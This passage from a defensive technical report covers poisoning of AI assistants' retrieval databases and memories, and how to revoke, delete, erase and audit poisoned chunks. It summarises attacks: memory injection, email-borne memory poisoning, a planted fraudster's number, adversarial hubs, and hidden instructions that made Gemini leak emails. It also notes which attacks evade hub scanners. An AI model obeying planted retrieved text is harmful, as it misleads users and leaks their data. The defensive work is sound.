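Correct memories about the same patient compete with the false ones, much as correct passages compete with a poisoned document. This fits the decline that Dong and colleagues saw with one of their hospital datasets. But Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients. Their attacker sent two to four requests with the added remark, whereas Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 attack requests per pair, so the low figures come partly from a weaker attack. Competition from correct memories also wouldn't protect a patient or product that the memory contains nothing about yet.

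Another doubt about MINJA is that it needs a memory that all users share, or a way to pose as the victim. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, call this impractical for personal assistants, where an attacker would need the user's login. They poisoned the memory through incoming email instead. Across five kinds of agent and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted messages, and about 60% later took effect. If these figures hold up outside the laboratory, the danger to personal assistants comes more from the content they read than from attackers talking to them directly.

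Attackers do not seem to use memory poisoning widely yet. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers have produced most of the demonstrations so far. He recommends storing the origin and date of every memory and letting unverified memories expire.

For revocation, each memory needs to be recorded under both the user in whose session the agent wrote it and the supplier of any document the agent had read. If only the user were recorded, a memory based on the fraudulent forum post would be listed under the customer who asked about it. Revoking the forum account would then leave the memory in place, and the customer would be the wrong person to revoke.

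An automatic trust score is a poor substitute for this record. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter in which a model rated each new memory before storage. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave 82 candidates the highest possible score and accepted them, but 54 were poisoned.

### Keeping the source out

If the company deletes the account's 25 chunks but changes nothing else, the next crawl will find the posts on the forum and load them again. The import program treats them as new because the index no longer contains them. The order of the steps therefore matters:

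1. Pause the connector and empty its queue of downloaded pages.
2. Add the account to a list of blocked identities that every connector checks.
3. Add the hashes of the poisoned chunks to a second list, which catches the same text under another name.
4. Delete the chunks and their derived copies.
5. Restart the connector and check that the next import refuses the posts.

The first list should contain the forum's internal number for the account, if there is one, because users can change their display names. The second list must contain only chunks that someone has confirmed as poisoned. If it contained everything a revoked user had posted, it would also block the manufacturer's safety notice that the user had copied.

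Hash lists fail if the attacker rewords the text or the company changes its splitter, since new chunk boundaries produce new hashes. A search for near-duplicates helps in both cases. The company also has to block other routes by which the text could enter the database. For example, an employee may have saved the thread as a PDF on a shared drive, and the connector for that drive can't filter by forum account.

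Restoring an old backup can also undo the revocation. Xu, Zhou and colleagues advise operators to keep the record of a revocation as long as any copy of the removed content exists, and to apply it whenever they restore a backup or rebuild the index.

The owner of a blocked account can open another, so the company can hold posts from new accounts until someone has checked them. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested checking before release with a simulated checker that had fallen behind, clean content took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of a few milliseconds. A human reviewer would take far longer, but if a help assistant imports the forum only once a day, new posts can wait until the next morning.

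### Appeal and readmission

A supplier can appeal a removal only if they learn of it and the company still has the evidence. The company should therefore keep the deleted chunks, their records and the reasons for the decision outside the index, and someone other than the original investigator should review them. The owner of a forum account may never know that a company's assistant used their posts, so the company has to schedule a review instead of waiting for an appeal.

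If the filter was mistaken, the company restores the chunks and removes both blocks. If an attacker stole the account and the owner has since recovered it, the company can restore the posts from before the theft and accept new posts. Anything posted while the attacker had control remains blocked.

A supplier who planted poison deliberately is a harder case, because later good behaviour proves little. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes attackers who build trust by contributing harmless material for a long time before they begin to poison, and calls this the hardest attack to detect. A trial period with 30 harmless posts would therefore not show that the supplier can be trusted.

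A detector can't settle the question either. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tuned one to a particular kind of poison, and it caught 125 of 128 examples of that kind but only 4 of 64 of another. It also wrongly rejected 65 of 320 clean texts, or about one in five. A supplier whose texts passed such a test might still be dangerous.

Some systems readmit a source with a lower trust level, so that its texts rank below others. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that an "untrusted" label applies equally to the harmless texts from the same channel. Ranking the printer forum's texts lower might hide the only correct answer to a question.

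Checking each new post before it enters the index is safer. If a readmitted user writes ten posts a month, the checks take 20 minutes a month, at the two minutes each assumed earlier. The company can skip this work by leaving the user blocked if other sources cover the same faults.

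## Hidden, deleted and erased vectors

When the invented company deletes the revoked account's 25 chunks, the database may confirm the deletion while the vectors are still in its files. The chunks are also still in last night's backup. It therefore helps to distinguish three states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hidden | Searches do not return the chunk, but the index still contains it |
| Deleted | The live index no longer contains the chunk |
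| Erased | Nobody can recover the chunk's text or vector from any storage, including replicas, logs and backups |

The company can stop an attack by hiding the chunks, as long as it hides them from every search the assistant can run. Deletion is safer in the long run, because hidden chunks will reappear if a programmer adds a new search function and forgets the quarantine filter.

Erasure matters when the chunks contain personal data or secrets. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding a record may not satisfy this right. It cites European guidelines (05/2019) as requiring verifiable and irreversible erasure that extends to backups. Those guidelines deal with removing results from search engines,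 so a company should ask a lawyer before applying that reading to a vector database.

The evidence copy that the company keeps outside the index in case of an appeal is an exception to erasure. It needs its own legal justification and a destruction date.

### Why cutting out a vector damages the index

Comparing a question with every stored vector gives exact results but is slow in a large collection. Most vector databases therefore use an approximate index, usually HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). HNSW is a layered graph in which each vector is a point linked to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at an entry point, moves to the linked point closest to the question, and continues until no linked point is closer. The upper layers have few points and long links, so the search covers most of the distance quickly. The bottom layer contains every point.

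In this invented example with one layer, each vector is a single number, and the distance between two vectors is the difference between their numbers. The points are P (1), Q (2), R (4), S (6) and T (7), and each has a link to the next. R is poisoned. A question with the value 6.8 enters at P:

| State of R | Path of the search | Closest point found |
|---|---|---|
| Present | P, Q, R, S, T | T |
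| Cut out with its links | P, Q | Q |
| Marked as deleted | P, Q, R, S, T | T |
| Cut out, with a new link from Q to S | P, Q, S, T | T |

After someone cuts out R, the search stops at Q. S and T are harmless and much closer to the question, but no path leads to them any more.

Points in a real index have many more links. Weaviate's *Vector index* documentation gives a default limit of 32 links per point, or 64 on the bottom layer. Removing one point therefore seldom cuts off others, but the damage can build up over many changes. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) proposes a backup index so that searches can still find points that have become unreachable.

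Repairing the graph takes work because a point may store only its outgoing links. According to *MERIT* (2026), finding every link to a deleted point requires either an index of reversed links or a scan of every point's list. MERIT's repair method connects the deleted point's surviving neighbours with short links. A minimum spanning tree, which connects them all with the smallest total length, would keep them reachable, but MERIT adds more links because a search also needs several short routes. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes another method, which reinserts the deleted point's neighbours into the graph.

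Many databases postpone this work with a tombstone, a mark that hides a deleted vector from search results while its data stays in the index. The search can still pass through the marked point, as in the third row of the table. Later, compaction rewrites the index files without the marked vectors. An operator can also rebuild the index by constructing a new graph from the remaining chunks.

A few tombstones slow searches very little. Chakraborttii and colleagues built a graph of 1,000 vectors and chose 50 for deletion. Removing these completely made searches only 4.3% faster than leaving them in the graph. It also changed 95% of the result lists, but the test questions were slight variations on the deleted vectors. The results for ordinary questions would probably change much less.

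The printer company's 25 chunks are 0.0125% of its index, so their effect on search speed is negligible. But after an attack like Snyk's on Qdrant, deleting the planted points would leave an index made up almost entirely of tombstones, and it would need to be rebuilt.

### How databases handle deletion

The products differ in how an operator selects chunks, when searches stop returning them, and when the vectors leave the index:

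| Database | Selection by | Hidden from search | Removed from the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma | Identifier or filter | After the delete call | Vectors still in the index file after deletion in one test |
| FAISS with an HNSW index | No delete function | Only if the application filters the results | When the operator builds a new index |
| Weaviate | Identifier or filter | When the replica that answers has processed the deletion | At a periodic cleanup |
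| Milvus 0.7.0 | Identifier | At the next write to disk | When the operator starts a compaction |
| Qdrant | Identifier or filter | When Qdrant has applied the request | When Qdrant rebuilds that part of the index |
| pgvector | SQL condition | When the database commits the deletion | When PostgreSQL cleans up the table |
| OpenSearch | Identifier or query | After OpenSearch marks the document | When OpenSearch merges its files |

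Qdrant can take a long time to remove a small number of deleted points. According to its *Optimizer*, the database divides a collection into segments and at first only marks deleted points. In the documented configuration, it rebuilds a segment to remove them when the segment has at least 1,000 points and more than 20% of them are marked. The company's 25 chunks can't trigger a rebuild on their own, because they make up at most 2.5% of any segment large enough to qualify.

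Any other rebuild of the segment also drops the deleted points. For example, Qdrant rebuilds its indexed segments when the collection's HNSW settings change, so an operator can change them to force a cleanup. On a large collection, the rebuild can keep the database busy for a long time.

PostgreSQL has a similar threshold, which matters for pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to it. *GaussDB-Vector* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that pgvector builds its indexes over PostgreSQL's own data pages. By default, PostgreSQL starts an automatic cleanup of a table only after at least 50 rows have been updated or deleted. Deleting 25 rows is not enough, so the operator should run the VACUUM command by hand.

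Weaviate's cleanup runs every 300 seconds by default, but an operator can set a minimum number of tombstones per cycle. One user's published configuration sets that minimum to 30,000. With that setting, cleanup would not remove the 25 tombstones until many more deletions had accumulated.

OpenSearch also marks a deleted document and leaves it in place. In the OpenSearch forum thread *Removing items from k-NN index*, Navneet explains that searches never return such a document and that background merges eventually remove it. An operator can request a merge that removes deleted documents, although it may skip files with few deletions. When deleting by query, the operator should avoid the `terminate_after` option, which makes OpenSearch stop collecting documents at a set number per shard (a part of the index) and could leave some of the chunks in place.

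DZone's *How Milvus Realizes the Delete Function* describes version 0.7.0, an early release, so its details may not apply to current versions. Milvus wrote the deleted identifiers to a separate file and left the vectors in place until someone started a compaction. The article describes deleted data as "no longer recoverable" after the next write to disk, but in this report's terms the data was only hidden at that point.

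### What Ghost Vectors recovered

Chakraborttii and colleagues stored 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts in Chroma and deleted 500 of them through its normal interface. Chroma stopped returning the deleted records, but the team read back all 500 vectors by opening the index file with hnswlib, the software library Chroma uses for HNSW. Each vector was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. An attacker would need access to the files to do the same, for example through a stolen backup or badly configured cloud storage.

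Chroma tells users that deleting a record removes its embedding, document and metadata and cannot be undone. This claim is consistent with the experiment if it applies only to Chroma's own interface. The preprint gives no version number and examines an index file on a local disk, so Chroma's distributed service may behave differently.

The team used a program called Vec2Text to turn the vectors back into text, a process known as embedding inversion. Vec2Text drafts a text, converts the draft into a vector, compares that vector with the recovered one and revises the draft to bring the two closer. One revision took about 31 milliseconds per record and brought the text to almost full quality.

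The reconstructions matched only part of the original wording, averaging 0.207 on ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much two texts share the same words in the same order. When the team replaced nearly all the information in the vectors with random noise, Vec2Text's output still scored about 0.073, because any fluent English shares some words with the original. The preprint's baseline of zero therefore makes the 0.207 score look more impressive than it is.

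Even a poor reconstruction can reveal personal data. Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from 98 records about living people. In a test on 50 deleted records with names or places that no remaining record mentioned, it recovered at least one such name or place from nine records.

The results varied greatly with the kind of text and the embedding model. The score for real intensive-care notes was below 0.01 until the team trained Vec2Text on medical text. The score for vectors from OpenAI's embedding models was 0.020, which weakens the preprint's claim that an attacker doesn't need to know the embedding model. To support that claim, the team used three other models to compare 50 finished reconstructions with the originals, but apparently did not try to invert those models' vectors.

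In a poisoning case, the danger is mainly to other people's privacy. An attacker who reconstructs the fraudulent printer posts learns nothing new, since the attacker wrote them. But if the account had also posted customers' names or addresses, reconstruction could expose those.

### The wider claims

Chakraborttii and colleagues conclude that deleted vectors persist in three independent systems, but only the Chroma test demonstrates this directly. Their FAISS index has no delete function, and their attempt to remove vectors produced an error. They then read back all 5,000 vectors, including the 500 they had labelled as deleted. This confirms that an operator can't delete from such an index, but it doesn't show that deleted vectors persist, because none were deleted. The preprint also states more broadly that FAISS doesn't support deletion, but according to DZone, some other index types do.

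Weaviate's disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. Chakraborttii and colleagues, who could not read Weaviate's files directly, infer from this that Weaviate does not reclaim the space in its graph. Their inference conflicts with Weaviate's documentation, which describes a periodic cleanup.

Disk use doesn't show whether Weaviate has cleared the tombstones that mark deleted vectors, because Weaviate stores its objects separately from the graph. In *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate*, DudaNogueira explains that space may stay occupied even after Weaviate has cleared every tombstone, because the object files shrink only after several rounds of compaction. In *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, ilsg published logs from a database of about 4 million vectors in which Weaviate cleared 162,375 tombstones in 45 seconds and disk use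 did not fall.

So the deleted data may be gone from the graph while copies remain in the object files. The data may persist in Weaviate, as the preprint claims, but the preprint's measurement doesn't show where or for how long.

The preprint also claims that Pinecone follows the same pattern, but the team tested neither Pinecone nor Qdrant. Qdrant's documentation confirms that it marks deleted vectors and describes their later removal, so they don't necessarily stay in its index indefinitely. Customers of a hosted service such as Pinecone usually can't inspect the index files, so they have to ask the provider when it physically removes deleted vectors and how long it keeps backups.

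### Destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose epoch key rotation as a remedy. When a user requests deletion, the system encrypts the user's vectors and then destroys the key. In their test, this took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and Vec2Text recovered none of the text.

The encrypted vectors stay in the graph as random-looking points. Searches found 90.4% of the correct top ten results, down from 100%, so the team recommends repairing the graph or removing the points later. For a company that can rebuild its index overnight, the speed of encryption matters less than the loss of search quality.

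The key must also be impossible to recover. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that deleting a key from SQLite, a small database program, left its data in unused parts of the database file. They recommend storing keys on separate hardware. If the vector database stores a chunk's text in SQLite, that text could survive deletion in the same way, so erasing the vectors alone may not be enough.

Key rotation doesn't protect copies made before the deletion, when the vectors were still unencrypted. Chakraborttii and colleagues acknowledge this, but their comparison gives a rebuild no credit for preventing recovery, because an attacker might likewise have copied the old file first. To erase backups by destroying a key, an operator would need to encrypt the data before the first backup and use a separate key for each source, so that destroying one key doesn't make other sources' chunks unreadable.

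The system produces a signed certificate containing the user's identifier, the old and new key periods and the time. The certificate shows that someone with the signing key recorded a key change, but it can't show that no copy of the old key exists.

### Removing the 25 chunks

For the invented company, a sensible order of work is:

1. Keep the chunks in quarantine on every search path, with the forum connector paused.
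2. Complete the evidence copy so that it covers all 25 chunks and their provenance records, and seal it.
3. List the account's chunks and delete them by identifier.
4. Check every replica, namespace and test database for further copies.
5. Start a compaction or rebuild.
6. Delete old backups or mark them as containing the poison.
7. Confirm the result and record how.

Investigators make the sealed copy before the deletion because a compaction can destroy the only stored copy of the vectors. They should keep it in encrypted storage that few people can open, with a hash of every file so that a later reviewer can detect changes.

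A metadata filter is useful for finding the chunks but risky for deleting them, because it would match every chunk from the forum if the loader had put the domain in the account field. Qdrant's *Points* describes a request that counts the matching records, which the company can run before deleting anything. If the count is 25, the company can list the records' identifiers, compare them with the evidence and delete only those records.

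The company also has to choose the right command, because Qdrant has one request that deletes points and another that deletes only their vectors. The second leaves the chunk's text and metadata in the database, where a keyword search might still return the text.

Namespaces are separate sections of one database, often one per customer or language. The same forum post may be stored in several namespaces under different identifiers. Weaviate calls its version tenants, and an operator can deactivate a tenant. According to Weaviate's *Consistency*, queries may still return the tenant's data for a while afterwards, so deactivation is not a reliable way to quarantine data in an emergency.

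### Replicas that miss the deletion

A replica is a copy of the data on another server, which keeps the assistant running if one server fails. A server that is offline during the deletion still has the 25 chunks when it returns. The database then finds chunks on one replica that are missing from another, which could mean that the first replica missed a deletion or that the second missed an insertion.

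Weaviate has three settings for this conflict:

| Setting | What happens to a chunk that one replica still has |
|---|---|
| NoAutomatedResolution | Weaviate may restore it on the other replicas |
| DeleteOnConflict | Weaviate deletes it everywhere |
| TimeBasedResolution | The later of the deletion and any new version wins |

TimeBasedResolution has been the default since version 1.36. If a server missed the deletion and still holds the old chunk, the deletion overrides the chunk because it is more recent. But if a connector loads the post again after the deletion, the new copy is more recent and is kept. The block on future imports therefore has to stay in place whichever setting the company uses.

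Weaviate can wait for one replica, a majority or all of them to confirm a deletion. With three replicas and the default majority setting, it reports success after two have confirmed. Choosing "all" for this deletion has little downside, and the request fails visibly if a server is offline. Weaviate's *Async Replication* describes a background process that compares replicas every 30 seconds by default. This process has been on by default since version 1.38 for collections with more than one replica.

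### What each check proves

No single check covers all three states:

| Check | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the delete request | The database accepted or applied the request | Other copies and the index files |
| Count of the account's chunks is zero | No visible record in that collection has the account's identifier | Copies with other metadata |
| Lookup of the 25 identifiers finds nothing | The servers that answered no longer return these records | Copies with new identifiers |
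| Search with each chunk's own vector finds nothing | That search path did not return the chunk | Other servers, and points the search missed |
| Compaction has finished | The new index files exclude the vectors marked when it ran | Old files, text storage and backups |
| Direct reading of the index files finds nothing | Those files do not contain the vectors | Every other file and copy |

The reply to a delete request means different things in different products. According to Chroma's *delete records*, the reply includes the number of deleted records, which should be 25. If the request includes a limit, as Chroma's *Distributed/Cloud Performance* recommends for very large deletions, the company must repeat the request until no matching records remain.

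Qdrant writes each change to a log before applying it. With the option `wait=true`, it normally replies only after applying the change. The Python client uses this option by default, but the REST API does not, so Qdrant may reply to a deletion request sent through the API before the chunks disappear from search.

Searching with a chunk's own vector is a strict test of retrieval, because a stored chunk has a similarity of 1 with itself and should come first. But HNSW searches are approximate and can miss a point. In Weaviate, the results also depend on the local index of the servers that handle the query, even if the operator asks for confirmation from all replicas. A lookup by identifier with the "all" setting is better evidence that every replica has processed the deletion.

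A chunk can also be missing from search results because the database hasn't indexed it yet. When Qdrant's `prevent_unoptimized` setting is on, the database stores some new points but leaves them out of search results until it has indexed them. If a connector had just reloaded the fraudulent posts, a search could find nothing now and return them an hour later. Qdrant reports how many points are waiting, and the investigator should repeat the search once that number reaches zero.

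It helps to also run every check on a harmless chunk that is certainly in the index. If a lookup doesn't find that chunk, the investigator may have connected to the wrong collection, and an empty result for the poisoned chunks would not be evidence that they are gone.

These checks confirm that known chunks are gone. Replaying users' questions can reveal poison that nobody has identified yet, which is a separate task.

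### How a backup brings the poison back

Suppose the company makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. It deletes the 25 chunks on 10 June and finishes compaction on 12 June. On 20 June a disk fails, and an engineer restores a backup. The result depends on which one:

| Backup from | State of the 25 chunks after the restoration |
|---|---|
| 9 June, before the deletion | Searches return them again |
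| 11 June, between deletion and compaction | Hidden, but the vectors are still in the files |
| 13 June, after compaction | Absent from the index files |

The backup of 9 June was made before anyone deleted these chunks, so it has no tombstones for them. If the company stores its quarantine list in the same database, restoring the backup also restores an old version of that list. A retrieval sanitizer might flag the seven chunks it flagged before but would let the account's other 18 through.

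The company should therefore keep a list of deleted identifiers and blocked accounts outside the vector database, as described earlier for revocations. After any restoration, an engineer applies this list before the assistant can use the database, then repeats the lookup of the 25 identifiers. The engineer must also restart with the current connector settings, because old settings could load the posts again.

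With a 30-day retention period, the last nightly backup from before the compaction expires in mid-July. If the law requires earlier erasure, the company has to delete the older backups or remove the chunks from them. Deleting them all would leave no way to recover from other faults, so the company should first make a new backup after the compaction and test that it can be restored.

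## How to check what is left in the index

After the deletion, the invented company's index holds 199,975 chunks. The checks in the previous section show only that 25 known chunks are gone. Nobody can show that a large index contains no poisoned chunks, because a fluent false statement looks like an honest one. The company can establish weaker claims, for example that every chunk matches a document in a source system, or that the share of poisoned chunks is below a stated rate.

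OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* advises operators to audit the knowledge base regularly for hidden code and poisoning. It also recommends accepting data only from verified sources, reviewing the combined dataset when data come from several sources, and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It does not explain how to do the audit, how often to repeat it or what result is good enough.

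OWASP published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth, down from eighth in the 2025 edition. OWASP (2026) attributes the update partly to research on thousands of real incidents. The ranking is relative to other risks, so the drop doesn't mean that vector databases have become safer.

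### Comparing the index with its sources

In a reconciliation, the company loads all the documents again from its 40 sources, cuts them up with the same parser and splitter as before, and compares the hashes of the new chunks with those in the index. It can also recalculate the vectors. Each kind of mismatch has harmless and hostile explanations:

| Mismatch | Harmless explanation | Possible attack |
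|---|---|---|
| A stored chunk has no counterpart in the sources | The author edited or deleted the page | Somebody wrote to the database directly, or posted a text briefly and withdrew it |
| A source text has no stored chunk | An import failed | Somebody deleted a correct passage so that a false one would rank higher |
| The text matches but the vector does not | The company changed its embedding model | Somebody moved the vector closer to popular questions |

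Suppose 1,200 stored chunks have no counterpart, and 1,150 of them match older versions of the same pages. Reading the other 50 takes less than two hours. After Snyk's attack on Qdrant, all 274,944 planted points would have appeared in the list of chunks with no counterpart.

Reconciliation misses any poisoned document that is still published at its source. For example, the fraudulent post about printer passwords would have matched the forum's copy exactly. Reconciliation also fails for uploads and old tickets unless the company kept the originals, and a new version of the splitter makes almost every hash differ.

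### Scanning old text again

When the company installs a better detector, it also has to rescan the stored chunks. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, the scan would again produce about 1,000 false hits. If the company stored the old verdicts, reviewers can read only the chunks that the new detector flags and the old one did not. This saves time, but any poisoned chunk that a reviewer wrongly released after the first scan stays in the index.

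Checks for hidden text need the original files and can be slow. The image comparison from the résumé study took almost 25 seconds per document, so 20,000 documents would take one machine nearly six days. A newer injection classifier would still miss plain false statements.

### Searching outward from known poison

The evidence copy still contains the vectors of the 25 deleted chunks. The company can use each vector as a query and read its nearest neighbours in the remaining index, which may include reworded copies that a hash comparison would miss. An exact search of every pair takes only about 5 million comparisons, so the company doesn't need to use the approximate HNSW search.

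Most of the neighbours will be harmless. In the toy printer example, the fraudulent text D had the vector (0.28, 0.96), and chunk B, a harmless remark about restarts, had (0, 1). Their similarity is 0.96, which is higher than D's similarity to the question it targeted (0.94). No similarity threshold separates poisoned text from harmless text on the same subject, so a person has to read the neighbours. Taking the 20 nearest neighbours of each deleted chunk gives at most 500 texts to read.

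The same false claim can also appear in documents whose vectors are far from those of the known poisoned documents. If the attacker put the fraudster's number into a post about paper jams, the post's vector would be close to those of other posts about paper jams. A keyword search for the number, written in several ways, would find it. Neither search helps against an unrelated attack by someone else.

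### Replaying users' questions

The company can run logged questions against both the preserved copy of the index and the cleaned one. It should switch off the assistant's tools first, so that replaying a question doesn't send a message or change a record.

With an exact search, deleting 25 chunks changes the retrieved passages only for questions that had fetched at least one of them. Suppose 140 of 10,000 logged questions had done so. If the assistant still gives the fraudster's number in reply to three of the 140, another chunk probably supplies it, and the attribution methods described earlier can find that chunk. The company should run each question several times on the index with and without the 25 chunks before it treats a difference as meaningful.

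This comparison cannot expose poison that is in both copies, because the poison affects both answers in the same way. It is more useful to answer each question with and without the forum, then check any conflicting answers against the manual. If only the forum covers a fault, there is no second answer to compare.

Replay also covers only questions people have already asked. At five passages per question, 10,000 questions fetch at most 50,000 different chunks, a quarter of the index. Good answers to the logged questions are little evidence of how the system will answer a question that is not in the log.

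### Hubs

Another kind of audit looks for hubs, the points mentioned earlier that lie close to unusually many queries. For a set of test queries *Q*, the number of times that chunk *x* appears among the top *k* results is:

$$N_k(x)=\big|\{q\in Q: x\in R_k(q)\}\big|$$

In spaces with many dimensions, these counts are very uneven, with some points appearing many times and others never. Hubs arise naturally in dense, central regions of the data, where a point is fairly close to many others, including some on unrelated subjects.

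An attacker can also make a hub. In Cisco's announcement of its hub scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala mention a crafted hub that came first for over 84% of test queries. That figure comes from *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), in which Zhang, Suya and colleagues used 25,000 captions to search a collection of 5,000 images. They averaged the vectors of 100 random captions, then slightly altered the pixels of an arbitrary image until its vector pointed as closely as possible towards that average. The altered image came first for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

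The result may not carry over to text databases. The embedding model keeps images and captions in separate regions, so a correct image has an average similarity of only 0.311 with its caption, while the altered image reached 0.392 with captions in general. When both the query and the stored item were images, which is closer to comparing text with text, hubs ranked first for only 4 to 20% of queries, depending on the model. They reached the top ten for 67 to 91%, but that collection had only 200 images. An attacker can also change an image imperceptibly, which isn't possible with the words of a text.

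Search engineers already correct for natural hubs by lowering the scores of items that match a bank of typical queries too well. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this correction cut the general hubs' share of first places from 85% to zero, but hubs aimed at one group of related captions still came first for 95% of those captions. The operator also has to recalculate the correction whenever somebody adds an item, because it doesn't affect a new hub until the next update.

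### How Cisco's scanner scores a chunk

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes Cisco's scanner. In the paper's tests, the scanner ran 10,000 queries, half randomly chosen stored vectors and half the centres of topic clusters. An operator can add real user questions. The scanner collects the top 20 results for each query and gives more weight to high ranks and close matches.

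Its main measure is a z-score based on the median count and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. With the customary scaling factor of 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score for bell-shaped data, the formula is:

$$z(x)=\frac{N_k(x)-\mathrm{median}}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}}$$

Suppose an index has seven chunks, and 45 test queries each fetch one chunk. The chunks are fetched 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 30 times. The median count is 3. The distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 27, and their median is 1. For the last chunk, *z* = 27/1.4826 ≈ 18.2, far above the value of 5 at which Habler and colleagues treat an item as a potential threat. An ordinary z-score would be only 2.4, because it uses the mean (6.4) and the standard deviation (9.7), both of which the count of 30 inflates.

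The scanner then sorts the queries into *m* topic clusters and measures how evenly a chunk's hits are spread over them. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of hits from cluster *j*, the normalised entropy is:

$$E=-\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j\ln p_j$$

An *E* of 0 means all the hits come from one topic, and 1 means every topic contributes equally. Suppose 15 of the 30 hits come from questions about printers, and five each from questions about invoices, holidays and network access. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so *E* = (½ ln 2 + ½ ln 6)/ln 4 ≈ 0.90. If 27 hits came from printer questions and one from each of the other topics, *E* would be about 0.31.

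The scanner tests stability by adding small random changes to the query vectors and counting the hits again. Habler and colleagues consider a chunk more suspicious if it keeps its hits. To find hubs aimed at a single subject, the scanner can calculate the z-score separately for the queries in each topic. It also groups near-identical chunks but gives large groups less weight, because these are often page templates. That rule might help an attacker who plants thousands of copies.

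A weighted sum of these scores determines the verdict. By default, the scanner labels the highest-scoring 1% of items as high risk. In the company's index, that would be about 2,000 chunks even if all of them were harmless.

### How well the scanner works

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three collections and counted how many were among the highest-scoring items:

| Collection | Items | Planted hubs | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
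|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (images) | 5,010 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Food-101 (images) | 5,010 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 5,008 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 5,008 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| FiQA (financial texts) | 5,005 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These are good results against attackers who did not know about the scanner. But only five of the 25 hubs were in a text collection, and the team created them by optimising vectors directly. Somebody with write access to the database could insert such a vector, but a forum user would have to find words that produce it.

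The stability test is hard to interpret. Habler and colleagues treat high stability as suspicious. Under strong noise, the hits of optimised hubs changed by less than 4%, while those of hubs made by averaging document vectors changed by up to 68%. The averaged hubs should therefore look less suspicious, but Habler and colleagues conclude that the test detects them.

To estimate false alarms, the team scanned 1 million ordinary web passages. All scored below 10, and 99% scored 2.3 or less. The planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17, so the team suggests investigating anything above 10. This threshold is uncertain because the team planted no hubs among the million passages, and scores from a collection of 5,000 items may not be comparable to those from a collection of 1 million.

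The formula above can also fail on a large index. With 10,000 queries and 20 results each, a scan records 200,000 hits, so at least 80% of a million passages get none. The median and the MAD are then both zero, and the formula divides by zero unless the operator adjusts it or runs many more queries. In the company's index, the same scan would average one hit per chunk.

The z-score also works less well when much of the collection is poisoned. Habler and colleagues measured how often a random hub scored higher than a random harmless item. Averaged over five collections, the hub scored higher 100% of the time when hubs made up at most 2% of the items, 92% at a share of 10% and 82% at 30%. In Snyk's attack, planted points outnumbered genuine ones by more than 1,500 to one, so the planted points would have set the median.

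### Popular pages and narrow targets

Legitimate pages can be hubs too. A page on how to contact support is relevant to almost every fault, and a glossary mentions every product. The number of irrelevant retrievals matters more than the total number of retrievals. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' image tests, up to 100 queries retrieved a natural hub that was relevant to only about 28 of them. An investigator should therefore read the queries that retrieved a suspected hub as well as its text.

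Counting hits can miss poison aimed at one question. If three of 10,000 test queries concern printer passwords, text D gets only about three hits, which doesn't stand out. The entropy score can miss it too. In Habler and colleagues' tests, hubs aimed at one topic had an entropy of 0.06, compared with 0.92 for general hubs, so they looked like ordinary pages on that measure.

Scanning by topic helps find hubs that target a single topic. Habler and colleagues put ten of these into a collection that also had 15 harmless general hubs. When they scanned the whole collection, the general hubs took all the top places. When they used only queries on the targeted topic, the scanner found all ten topic-specific hubs. An operator who doesn't know which topic was targeted has to scan every topic and review a list for each. An attack aimed at a single question is narrower still, and the team acknowledges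 that attacks with few retrievals may escape detection.

It is also unclear how often attackers use hubs. The report lists several incidents as evidence of the danger, including GeminiJack, in which hidden instructions in one shared Google document made Gemini leak private emails. Its description of that case does not show that the document was a hub.

### What a random sample can prove

A random sample can give a limit on every kind of poison that a careful reader would recognise. If a share *p* of the chunks is poisoned, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chunks include no poison is about (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

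$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If someone reads 3,000 chunks and finds no poison, the bound is about 0.1%. That still allows about 200 poisoned chunks in an index of 200,000. At the two minutes per chunk assumed earlier, a tighter bound quickly becomes expensive:

| Chunks read, none poisoned | Poisoned chunks that may remain | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
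| 300 | about 2,000 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | about 200 | 100 hours |
| 28,000 | about 20 | 930 hours |

The middle column gives upper limits, so the true number may be zero. These limits assume that readers recognise every poisoned chunk they see. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for 3,000 chunks rises to about 250.

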